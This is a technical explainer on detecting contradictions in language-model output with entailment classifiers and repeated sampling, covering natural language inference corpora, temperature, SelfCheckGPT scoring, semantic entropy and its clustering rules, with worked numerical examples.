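# Detecting contradictions in generated text with entailment models and repeated sampling

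## Entailment, contradiction and repeated sampling: the basic ideas

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, which sometimes contradict each other. To detect such conflicts, researchers draw several outputs and use a program to check whether they agree. They treat disagreement as evidence that the model lacks the fact. The method needs no reference answer or database, so it also works on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

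In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Each of those outputs is a sample, meaning one of several outputs drawn from the same model for the same prompt. A person has only one birthday, so any two of the dates contradict each other. A reader who has never heard of Kalai can therefore tell that at least two of the three dates are wrong, but cannot tell from the comparison alone that all three are wrong.

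### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or program receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that a reader who accepts the premise should accept the hypothesis. Contradiction means that the two cannot both be true of the same situation. Neutral covers everything else.

One text can entail another without being entailed by it. For example, "A cat is sleeping under the couch" entails "There is an animal present" (*Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, 2019). Swapping the sentences changes the label to neutral, because the animal could be a dog. Many detectors treat two texts as having the same meaning if each entails the other, a test known as bidirectional entailment.

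In practice, contradiction is defined more loosely than "cannot both be true". In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) count two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously", whereas the strict logical definition requires that no possible world make both true. By their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. They also gathered 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. Mismatched numbers or dates accounted for 29% of them and negation for under 18%, so a program that only looked for the word "not" would miss most.

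Programs learn the three labels from large collections of sentence pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how one such collection, the Stanford corpus SNLI, was built. Online workers saw the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Four more people then relabelled each of roughly 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five people chose the same label for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%, and they agreed least about the neutral label.

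Photo captions are short and literal. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same procedure but took their premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Their corpus of 433,000 pairs, usually called MultiNLI or MNLI, has almost the same rate of unanimity. One pair consists of "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Three annotators chose neutral and one chose entailment, and the one was not clearly mistaken. The official label on such a pair is the majority opinion, so a classifier trained on the corpus learns to predict majority opinions about sentences that people wrote on request. Those opinions assume that both sentences in a pair describe the same situation.

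### How a program judges a pair

An NLI classifier is a fairly small language model with extra training on pairs like these. The usual input format comes from *BERT* (2018), an influential early model. It joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. This lets the network relate every word of one text to every word of the other, such as "cat" to "animal". The last layer produces three raw scores, one per label. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction become about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

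Much of the work on conflicting samples uses a classifier from the DeBERTa family. In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave each word two vectors, one for its content and one for its position relative to other words, and used both to determine how strongly one word influences another. They reasoned that "deep" and "learning", for example, depend on each other far more when they are side by side than when they are in separate sentences. The large version of DeBERTa picks the right MNLI label 91.1% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing, but this accuracy may not carry over from MNLI's sentences to chatbot output.

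The alternative is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that is asked in ordinary words whether one text entails another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gave GPT-3.5 a question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They included the question because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". When they tried DeBERTa instead, they put the question before each answer.

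### Sampling and temperature

The randomness comes from how a model picks its next token, a word or piece of a word. At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a pseudo-random number generator draws one token. That token is added to the input for the next step, so a small early difference can change the rest of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens. They add that fixing the seed, the generator's starting number, reproduces an output only if everything else stays the same. On a commercial service, how requests are batched and small numerical differences can shift the probabilities before a token is drawn.

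A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is. It divides every raw score *z* before softmax:

$$P(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 1. At a temperature of *T* = 1, it picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At *T* = 0.1, the gap grows to 10 and it picks that token more than 99.99% of the time. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that a temperature near 0 amounts to always taking the most likely token, while a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

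Samples drawn at temperatures near 0 would agree almost regardless of what the model had learned, so detectors sample at a higher temperature. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), one of the first such detectors, generated the text under test at temperature 0 and then 20 further versions at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues used 0.1 for the main answer and 1 for ten samples. Users of some newer models have to accept the provider's setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model silently ignores any temperature a user sets.

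### Why disagreement might point to missing knowledge

Manakul and colleagues explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of him gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a tiny one. After "John Smith is a", the training text supports no particular profession, so the probability is spread over many words. Repeated samples then differ, and each is probably false of the John Smith in question. Birthdays are similar, since nothing about a person predicts the date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

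All this rests on an assumption that Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) make explicit and test in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. Its most usable form is that a correct output resembles the other outputs for the same question more than an incorrect output does. They generated many outputs per question on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and the writing of database queries, and compared how similar correct and incorrect outputs were, on average, to the rest. The pattern was widespread, though its strength varied with the task. However, Xiao and colleagues warn that a difference in averages across a whole dataset is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on individual questions.

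### Conflict, error, hallucination and confabulation

A contradiction is a relation between two texts, whereas a factual error is a mismatch between one text and the world. A careful reader can therefore find a contradiction without knowing any facts. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which makes them one kind of error. Following earlier writers, they separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality.

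Farquhar and colleagues consider "hallucination" too broad a category and define a narrower one, confabulation. A confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the G12C variant of the KRAS protein, which is correct, and sometimes the G12D variant, which is not. A system that discarded both conflicting answers would lose the correct one.

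Repeated sampling may catch confabulations, but it can't detect an error that is the same in every sample, because the samples don't conflict. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, for example, every sample may repeat it too. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that consistency can then be high even though the model is confidently wrong.

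### What gets compared with what

Detectors for short answers compare the sampled answers in pairs. Ten samples make 45 pairs, or 90 judgements if the program checks entailment in both directions. These detectors usually test whether two answers mean the same thing, and answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the stard10 protein does, one sample mentioned cell migration, another the recombination of genes and a third the breakdown of fats. One protein could in principle do all three, but the answers still count as scattered because none entails another. The scatter was a useful warning here, since none of the three matches the reference answer, which describes a protein that transports lipids.

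For longer texts, SelfCheckGPT compares one sentence from a passage with each of 20 resampled passages, using the resampled passage as premise and the sentence as hypothesis. A resampled passage may not mention what the sentence claims. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies, where one version of a sentence would describe the subject's family and the next the subject's profession. Such differences reflected uncertainty about the order of the facts and were little evidence of whether the model would get them right.

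One can also compare sentences within a single text, without resampling. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check logical proofs, and found explanations that contradicted themselves and verdicts that flipped halfway through. Long texts require many comparisons, since a document of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs. This method also misses inconsistencies between separate outputs. For example, models in the same study often wrote proof steps that they rejected as invalid when checking them alone.

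### Comparison and aggregation

However the texts are paired, a detector has two steps. The comparison step scores how far two answers agree, and the aggregation step reduces the resulting grid of scores to one number. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) calls these the operator and the aggregator.

A model asked three times for the capital of France might answer "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of France is Madrid" and "It's Paris". A good comparison step matches the two Paris answers and separates the Madrid answer from both. The aggregation step could then report that one of the three pairs agrees. It could also group the answers by meaning, which gives a cluster of two and a cluster of one, and measure how evenly the samples are spread across the clusters. This is the idea behind semantic entropy. If the comparison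 step wrongly separates "It's Paris" from "The capital of France is Paris", both methods treat all three answers as different and overstate the uncertainty.

Hoche and colleagues argue that research has mostly refined the aggregation step while using off-the-shelf models for the comparison step, and that these models limit detectors' accuracy. To test this, they trained a new comparison model and put it into existing detectors without changing the aggregation step. Results improved in 120 of 126 settings. Because only the comparison model had changed, the gain is good evidence that the comparison step had been limiting accuracy.

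### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives six answers a suspicion score, and someone then checks the answers by hand.

| Answer | Suspicion score | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.2 | right |
| F | 0.1 | wrong |

If the detector flags every answer scoring above 0.5, it flags A, B and C. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here two out of three. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, also two out of three, because it misses F. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags only A, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to a third.

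AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has nine such pairs, and the wrong answer scores higher in five, for an AUROC of 0.56. Most of the shortfall comes from answer F, which behaves like a misconception that the model repeats in every sample. Without answer F, the AUROC would be 0.83.

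The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each wrong answer in the ranking. Here the precision is 1 at A, 2/3 at C and 1/2 at F, so the average is 0.72. Chance level for this measure is the share of wrong answers in the data, so a score means little without it. Human checkers judged 72.96% of the sentences in the SelfCheckGPT test set to be non-factual, so random ranking would score 72.96 out of 100. A simple method based on the model's own token probabilities reached 83.21, about ten points above chance.

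The same measures apply to the comparison step alone, with contradictory pairs in place of wrong answers, but a good AUROC can be misleading when contradictions are rare. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on 1,143 pairs of claims and Wikipedia sentences, of which only 66 were contradictions. They had picked pairs that another classifier had already labelled as entailment or contradiction, so the test was harder than everyday use. The AUROC for contradiction was 0.91 and recall was 92%, but precision was 16%, meaning that about five of every six pairs the classifier marked as contradictory were not.

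## Formal methods: from repeated samples to a disagreement score

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both start from repeated samples. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of one text, so it can identify a doubtful sentence in an otherwise accurate biography, but semantic entropy gives each question a single score, which rises as the sampled answers disagree more. Both calculations are short, but small choices in them can change a score a lot.

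### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of a main response *R* with *N* further samples from the same prompt. In most versions, each comparison produces a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the sample supports the sentence and 1 means it does not. The sentence's score is the average over the *N* samples. Manakul and colleagues use 20 samples, so a passage of eight sentences takes 160 comparisons.

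They tried five ways of making the comparison. The one that matters most here uses only two of an NLI classifier's three raw scores, or logits, $z_e$ for entailment and $z_c$ for contradiction:

$$P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)=\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_c)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the *i*-th sentence and $S^n$ the *n*-th sample. The sentence's score is then

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{NLI}}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)$$

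### The missing neutral label

Leaving out the neutral logit changes the score greatly when a sample is unrelated to the sentence. Suppose the logits are −1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 5 for neutral, meaning that the texts neither support nor contradict each other. A softmax over all three gives neutral 99.1%, contradiction 0.7% and entailment 0.2%. The SelfCheckGPT formula gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73. This fairly high contradiction score depends only on how the remaining 1% of probability is divided between contradiction and entailment.

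The two-label score depends only on the difference between $z_c$ and $z_e$, so it is the same whether the neutral logit is 5 or −5. The formula gives the probability of contradiction assuming the pair is not neutral, even when the classifier assigns nearly all its probability to neutral.

Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, the documentation page for a classifier built for SelfCheckGPT, says that the developers trained it on all three labels and then removed the neutral output. In the page's example, the premise is that Kyle Walker will remain Manchester City captain after reports about his private life, and the hypothesis is "Kyle Walker has a personal issue". The output is 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction. A reader can't tell from these two numbers whether the classifier gave neutral 10% of the probability, with about 64% for entailment and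 26% for contradiction, or 90%, with about 7% and 3% for the others.

The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT handles irrelevant samples differently. It prompts a general-purpose language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the program again averages over the samples. A sample that never mentions the sentence's subject doesn't support the sentence, so the correct reply is "No", which gives the maximum score of 1.

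A hypothetical example shows how much these rules differ. A biography contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds". Of five samples, two also give Leeds as her birthplace and three don't mention a birthplace. We assume that each of those three produces the logits above, and that each of the two that mention Leeds produces 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction.

| Comparison | Supporting sample | Silent sample | Sentence score |
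|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, neutral dropped | 0.007 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| NLI, all three labels | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Prompted Yes/No | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

None of the samples contradicts the sentence, yet its score ranges from almost zero to 0.60 depending on the rule. The best rule depends on why the samples don't mention the claim. If the model invented an award, its absence from the other samples is informative, but the three-label score stays close to zero. If the samples merely include different facts from a long life, the omission means little, and the prompted rule penalises a true sentence. Dropping the neutral label is hard to defend in either case, because the score for a sample that doesn't mention the claim then depends on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits, even though the classifier gave both labels little probability.

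### The other three comparisons

BERTScore measures how alike two sentences are by matching the vectors that a language model assigns to their words. For each sentence in the main response, SelfCheckGPT finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these best similarities over the samples and subtracts the result from 1. The measure does not test for contradiction. "She was born on 3 July" and "She was born on 15 June" conflict, but they can score as similar because they share most of their words.

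In the question-answering version, a program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers them twice, once from the main response and once from a sample. The simplest score is the share of questions on which the two answers differ. The full formula also gives less weight to questions that cannot be answered from the text, which is another way to handle missing information.

The n-gram version builds a very small language model by counting words or short runs of words in the samples and the main response, then uses it to calculate the probability of each word in the sentence. If all the texts together contain 2,000 words, a word that occurs once has a probability of 1/2,000, and its negative logarithm is 7.6. For a word that occurs 21 times, the negative logarithm is 4.6. The sentence's score is either the average or the largest of these numbers, so it can exceed 1. This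 method takes little compute because it needs no neural network after sampling, but it gives a synonym as high a score as an invented detail.

### From sentences to a whole response

Manakul and colleagues score a whole passage by averaging its sentence scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on the same generated responses, made two changes to the NLI version. They kept all three labels, and they took the highest sentence score instead of the average:

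$$s=\max_j\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{contradiction}\mid \text{sample}_k,\ \text{sentence}_j)$$

They used *K* = 5 samples and a different classifier, RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI. When a multiple-choice answer was only a letter, they replaced it with the text of the option, because "B" alone has no content for an NLI classifier to compare.

Taking the maximum sentence score suits a benchmark that labels each response as a whole, because one false sentence can make a response wrong. A response whose four sentences score 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85 has an average of 0.25, which could easily go unflagged, but a maximum of 0.85. However, longer responses are more likely to produce a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly gave 5% of correct sentences a high score, independently of one another, about 40% of ten-sentence responses with no false sentences would contain at least one false alarm.

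In the same benchmark, Li and colleagues kept the average for the BERTScore version. Their two SelfCheckGPT detectors therefore differ in both comparison and aggregation, so a gap between their results cannot be attributed to the comparison step alone. Their results for "SelfCheckGPT-NLI" also don't describe the original formula, which could give a completely different score on a response full of claims that the samples never mention.

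### Semantic entropy: sampling and grouping

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln *k* when *k* outcomes are equally likely.

Applied directly to text, this formula treats every wording as a separate outcome. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, illustrates the problem with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, although the total probability of answering Paris is now 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

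A real model can produce far too many wordings to list, so the method works from a sample. Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten answers at temperature 1. At each step, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, with a maximum of 50 tokens. They didn't find the method very sensitive to these settings. Kuhn and colleagues, working with older models, got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and at 1.5 many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the source passage, which are hard for a classifier to sort by meaning.

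The program then sorts the answers into meaning clusters:

1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster, attaching the question to both. Check whether the old answer entails the new one and whether the new one entails the old.
3. If both checks return entailment, add the new answer to that cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
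4. If no cluster fits, start a new one.
5. Go on until no answers are left.

Step 2 tests for bidirectional entailment, which can differ from sameness of meaning. The test is strict enough to separate answers that don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and one gave 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in two clusters and flagged a confabulation.

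This procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revisits an earlier decision. The order of the answers can therefore change the clusters when classifier errors make equivalence non-transitive. Suppose a classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A, and C fails the comparison with A and starts a second cluster. If B arrives first, both others join it in a single cluster. With each answer counting equally, the entropy is 0.64 nats in the first case and 0 in the second. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it caused no noticeable problem in practice, since most of the equivalences they inspected were clear-cut.

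### The likelihood-based formula

Once the program has its clusters, it needs a probability for each. The first method uses the model's own token probabilities. A whole answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.8 each give 0.107 and twenty give 0.012, so the longer answer would get about a ninth of the weight of the shorter one even if the model was equally sure of every token. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers the same score, equivalent to 0.8 per token. They call this length normalisation and admit that it has little theoretical justification, though it tends to work.

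Writing $\tilde p(s)$ for the resulting value of answer *s*, the probability of cluster $C_i$ and the semantic entropy are

$$P(C_i)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}\tilde p(s)}{\sum_{s}\tilde p(s)},\qquad \text{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i)$$

The denominator, which sums over all the sampled answers, is needed because length-normalised values can add up to more than 1. If "The capital of France is Paris" has a value of 0.7, "It's Paris" 0.5 and "The capital of France is Madrid" 0.3, the Paris cluster totals 1.2. Dividing by the overall total of 1.5 gives 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Madrid, so the entropy is 0.50 nats.

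The original paper, by Kuhn and colleagues, instead took the plain average of −ln *P* over the clusters, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. For clusters with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that average is 1.34, whereas the entropy is 0.90. They described their formula as an unbiased estimator, but it isn't, because it counts each cluster only once. An average over samples would be unbiased if the cluster probabilities were known, since common meanings turn up more often in the sample. In a blog post about the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting each term by its probability gave much better results. Because the formulas differ, scores from the two papers are not on the same scale.

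Another difficulty is that short answers often repeat word for word. A program that adds the probability of "Paris" every time it appears weights the answer twice, by its probability and by its frequency. If three wordings with different meanings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and appear six times, three times and once, adding the probabilities for all ten samples gives weights of 3.6, 0.9 and 0.1. This lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, part of a library for measuring model uncertainty, includes an option to count each distinct wording only once.

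### The counting formula

Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. GPT-4 did not when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they also proposed a discrete version that uses only the text of the answers. It takes the share of samples in a cluster as the probability of that cluster. If $n_i$ of the *M* answers are in cluster *i*,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{discrete}}=-\sum_i\frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

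Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it plugs the observed frequencies into the definition of entropy (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*). For the three answers about France it gives 0.64 nats, compared with 0.50 from the likelihoods, because the Madrid answer now counts for a third. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detected errors about equally well, which is convenient because the counting version is simpler, works with any chatbot and avoids the problems of length and repeated wordings.

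Now take ten answers to one question, of which six share a meaning, three share another and one stands alone. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.306+0.361+0.230\approx 0.90\text{ nats}$$

Next, let the comparison step make a mistake. Three of the six equivalent answers give a full date and three give only the year, and the program separates them. The clusters now have sizes 3, 3, 3 and 1:

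$$-(3\times 0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=1.084+0.230\approx 1.31\text{ nats}$$

The score has risen by almost half, although the answers have not changed. A system that refuses to answer above 1 nat would now refuse this question. It also could not distinguish this question from one where the model really gave four different answers in those proportions, since both score 1.31.

In general, splitting a cluster of probability *p* into two equal halves adds *p* ln 2 to the entropy, here 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.42. Wrong splits therefore raise the score most in large clusters, where many of the model's answers agree. A wrong merge lowers the score. Placing the lone answer with the group of three reduces it from 0.90 to 0.67, and placing the groups of six and three together reduces it to 0.33, which hides most of the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues found a case in which their system merged "brain" with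 "central nervous system", although the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames.

### Other ways to combine the same judgements

Entropy has no fixed upper limit, because its maximum grows with the number of samples. Ten answers with ten meanings score ln 10, or 2.30, while five answers with five meanings score 1.61. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of detectors on small open models, divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples so that scores run from 0 to 1. The two results from earlier in this section become 0.39 and 0.57. When every question gets the same number of samples, the division doesn't change the rankings, so the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen on one scale doesn't work on the other.

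One can also skip the clusters and average agreement over all pairs of answers. Cherif does this in a separate detector, which breaks each answer into claims and measures the fraction of claims that two answers share. If agreement is yes or no, the clusters of six, three and one contain 15 + 3 + 0 = 18 agreeing pairs out of 45, so the disagreement score is 1 − 18/45 = 0.60. The wrong split leaves nine agreeing pairs and raises the score to 0.80.

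A third approach uses degrees of entailment instead of a yes-or-no decision. McCabe and colleagues describe a measure from earlier work that links each pair of answers with a weight *w*, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting network to calculate a "soft" number of meanings. For two answers, counting each as fully entailing itself, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + *w*), which gives one meaning when *w* = 1, two when *w* = 0 and about 1.3 when *w* = 0.5. A borderline judgement therefore shifts the score slightly instead of moving an answer to another cluster. Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, two later generalisations of semantic entropy, also use degrees of similarity, but McCabe and colleagues object that they are harder to interpret and add settings that the user has to choose.

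Implementations that go by the name of semantic entropy also differ in how they sample and compare:

| Implementation | Temperature | Samples | Comparison step | Cluster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 0.5 worked best | 10 | DeBERTa classifier | likelihoods |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 1 | 10 | prompted GPT-3.5 | likelihoods or counts |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 5 | RoBERTa classifier | likelihoods, or equal weights if any are missing |
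| Cherif | 0.7 | 5 | NLI classifier | counts, rescaled to 0–1 |

Li and colleagues chose RoBERTa only because the usual DeBERTa model would not run in their software. They note that this choice affects only the judgements used to form the clusters. However, those judgements can change the score substantially, as in the example of the split cluster.

### How many comparisons it takes

Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 judgements. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and 20 answers form 190 pairs.

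The greedy procedure usually needs far fewer comparisons, because it compares a new answer with one representative of each cluster rather than with every earlier answer. If all ten answers mean the same, each of the last nine matches the first, for a total of nine comparisons, or 18 judgements. The program has to make all 45 comparisons only when all ten answers differ in meaning.

For clusters of six, three and one, the number of comparisons depends on the order in which the meanings first appear. It is lowest, at 12, when the largest cluster starts first and the smallest last. The other five answers in the largest cluster then take one comparison each, the first answer in the middle cluster takes one, its other two take two each, and the lone answer takes two. The total is highest, at 22, when the smallest cluster starts first and the largest last. Each comparison needs a judgement in each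 direction, so the method takes 24 to 44 judgements instead of 90. A program can save a few more by skipping the second direction whenever the first fails.

In practice, answers tend to fall into few clusters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found that ten answers formed 1.9 clusters on average when the model's main answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Using only one representative per cluster saves comparisons, but a single misjudged pair can put an answer in the wrong cluster, and the program never makes the other comparisons that might have exposed the mistake.

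Generating the answers often takes more computation than comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues note that their classifier was so much smaller than the main model that it judged a pair faster than the main model could generate one token. A prompted judge takes more computation than a small classifier. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes very roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and they consider about five samples plenty.

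### Applying semantic entropy to longer texts

Two paragraphs rarely entail each other in full because each makes many claims, so clustering whole paragraphs would put nearly every sample in its own cluster. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues first had a program break the text into single factual claims. For each claim, a language model then wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, without having to follow the original paragraph's wording or order. The program clustered those three answers with the original claim, computed the discrete entropy, and averaged it over the claim's questions.

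This avoids a problem with SelfCheckGPT, whose samples may not mention the claim being checked. Here every new answer addresses the claim. For example, a claim about a birthplace is compared with three answers to a question about the birthplace. The calculation also includes the original claim. For short answers, by contrast, Farquhar and colleagues compute the entropy from the ten samples alone and check the accuracy of a separate answer drawn at low temperature. The score is therefore the same whether that answer matches the group of six samples, the group of three or the single sample.

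The drawback is a longer chain of steps, each of which can fail. A badly written question may have several correct answers, and the variation among them would look like confabulation. The scores are also coarse. Four answers can form only five combinations of cluster sizes, so the entropy for one question is always 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39 nats, and one misjudged answer can move a claim from 0 to 0.56.

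## Formal analysis: when mutual entailment amounts to the same meaning

Semantic entropy is computed over clusters of answers, which depend on a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. Under the usual rule, bidirectional entailment, each answer must entail the other. This works well for paraphrases such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". The rule is harder to defend when one answer merely gives more detail than the other, and relaxing it can make the clusters depend on the order of the answers.

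### What clusters require

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, points out that an equivalence relation is both necessary and sufficient for sorting texts into groups that don't overlap. For sameness of meaning to be an equivalence relation, it must be reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A), and transitive (if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C).

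Strict logical entailment in both directions is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because every statement entails itself, and symmetric because the test checks both directions. It is also transitive, because if A and B are true in exactly the same situations, and so are B and C, then A and C are too.

Transitivity also justifies comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster. Suppose *r* and *m* are in the same cluster. A new answer that matches *r* must also match *m*, and one that matches *m* must also match *r*. Comparing it with either therefore gives the same result, and Farquhar and colleagues arbitrarily use the first member. Without transitivity, this shortcut can put an answer in the wrong cluster.

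Classifiers learn a looser kind of entailment, which can break transitivity even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose one answer counts as entailing another if it makes the other at least 95% likely, and suppose A, B and C are each true in 100 equally likely situations. If A and B share 95 of these situations, and B and C also share 95, both pairs pass the test in both directions. But A and C may share only 90, and then they fail.

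### How the order of arrival can change the clusters

Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test for their biographies, because DeBERTa missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", because each full date entails the year. The two full dates don't match, because they contradict each other.

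Suppose a program receives these three answers and compares each new one with the first member of each existing cluster:

| Order of arrival | Clusters | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, 1 October 1998, 5 March 1998 | all three together | 0 |
| 1 October 1998, 1998, 5 March 1998 | 1 October with 1998; 5 March alone | 0.64 |
| 5 March 1998, 1998, 1 October 1998 | 5 March with 1998; 1 October alone | 0.64 |

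In two of the six possible orders, "1998" comes first, and the score then shows no disagreement even though two of the answers conflict. This happens because the relaxed rule isn't transitive, even though every pairwise judgement is correct. The strict rule gives three clusters and an entropy of 1.10 in any order.

A better clustering procedure can't fix this, because separate clusters can't group all compatible answers without also grouping conflicting ones. "1998" would have to share a cluster with each full date, which would put the two conflicting dates in the same cluster.

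Comparing every pair of answers can help when the relation is sound and the judge only makes random mistakes. In Liu's method, semantic spectral entropy, a language model judges every pair, and the program links the answers judged equivalent. Liu treats each verdict as partly random, with one probability of a link for answers that mean the same thing and another for answers that don't. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network to look for densely linked groups. Six equivalent answers form 15 pairs, so if the judge misses two, the other 13 links can still be enough to identify the group.

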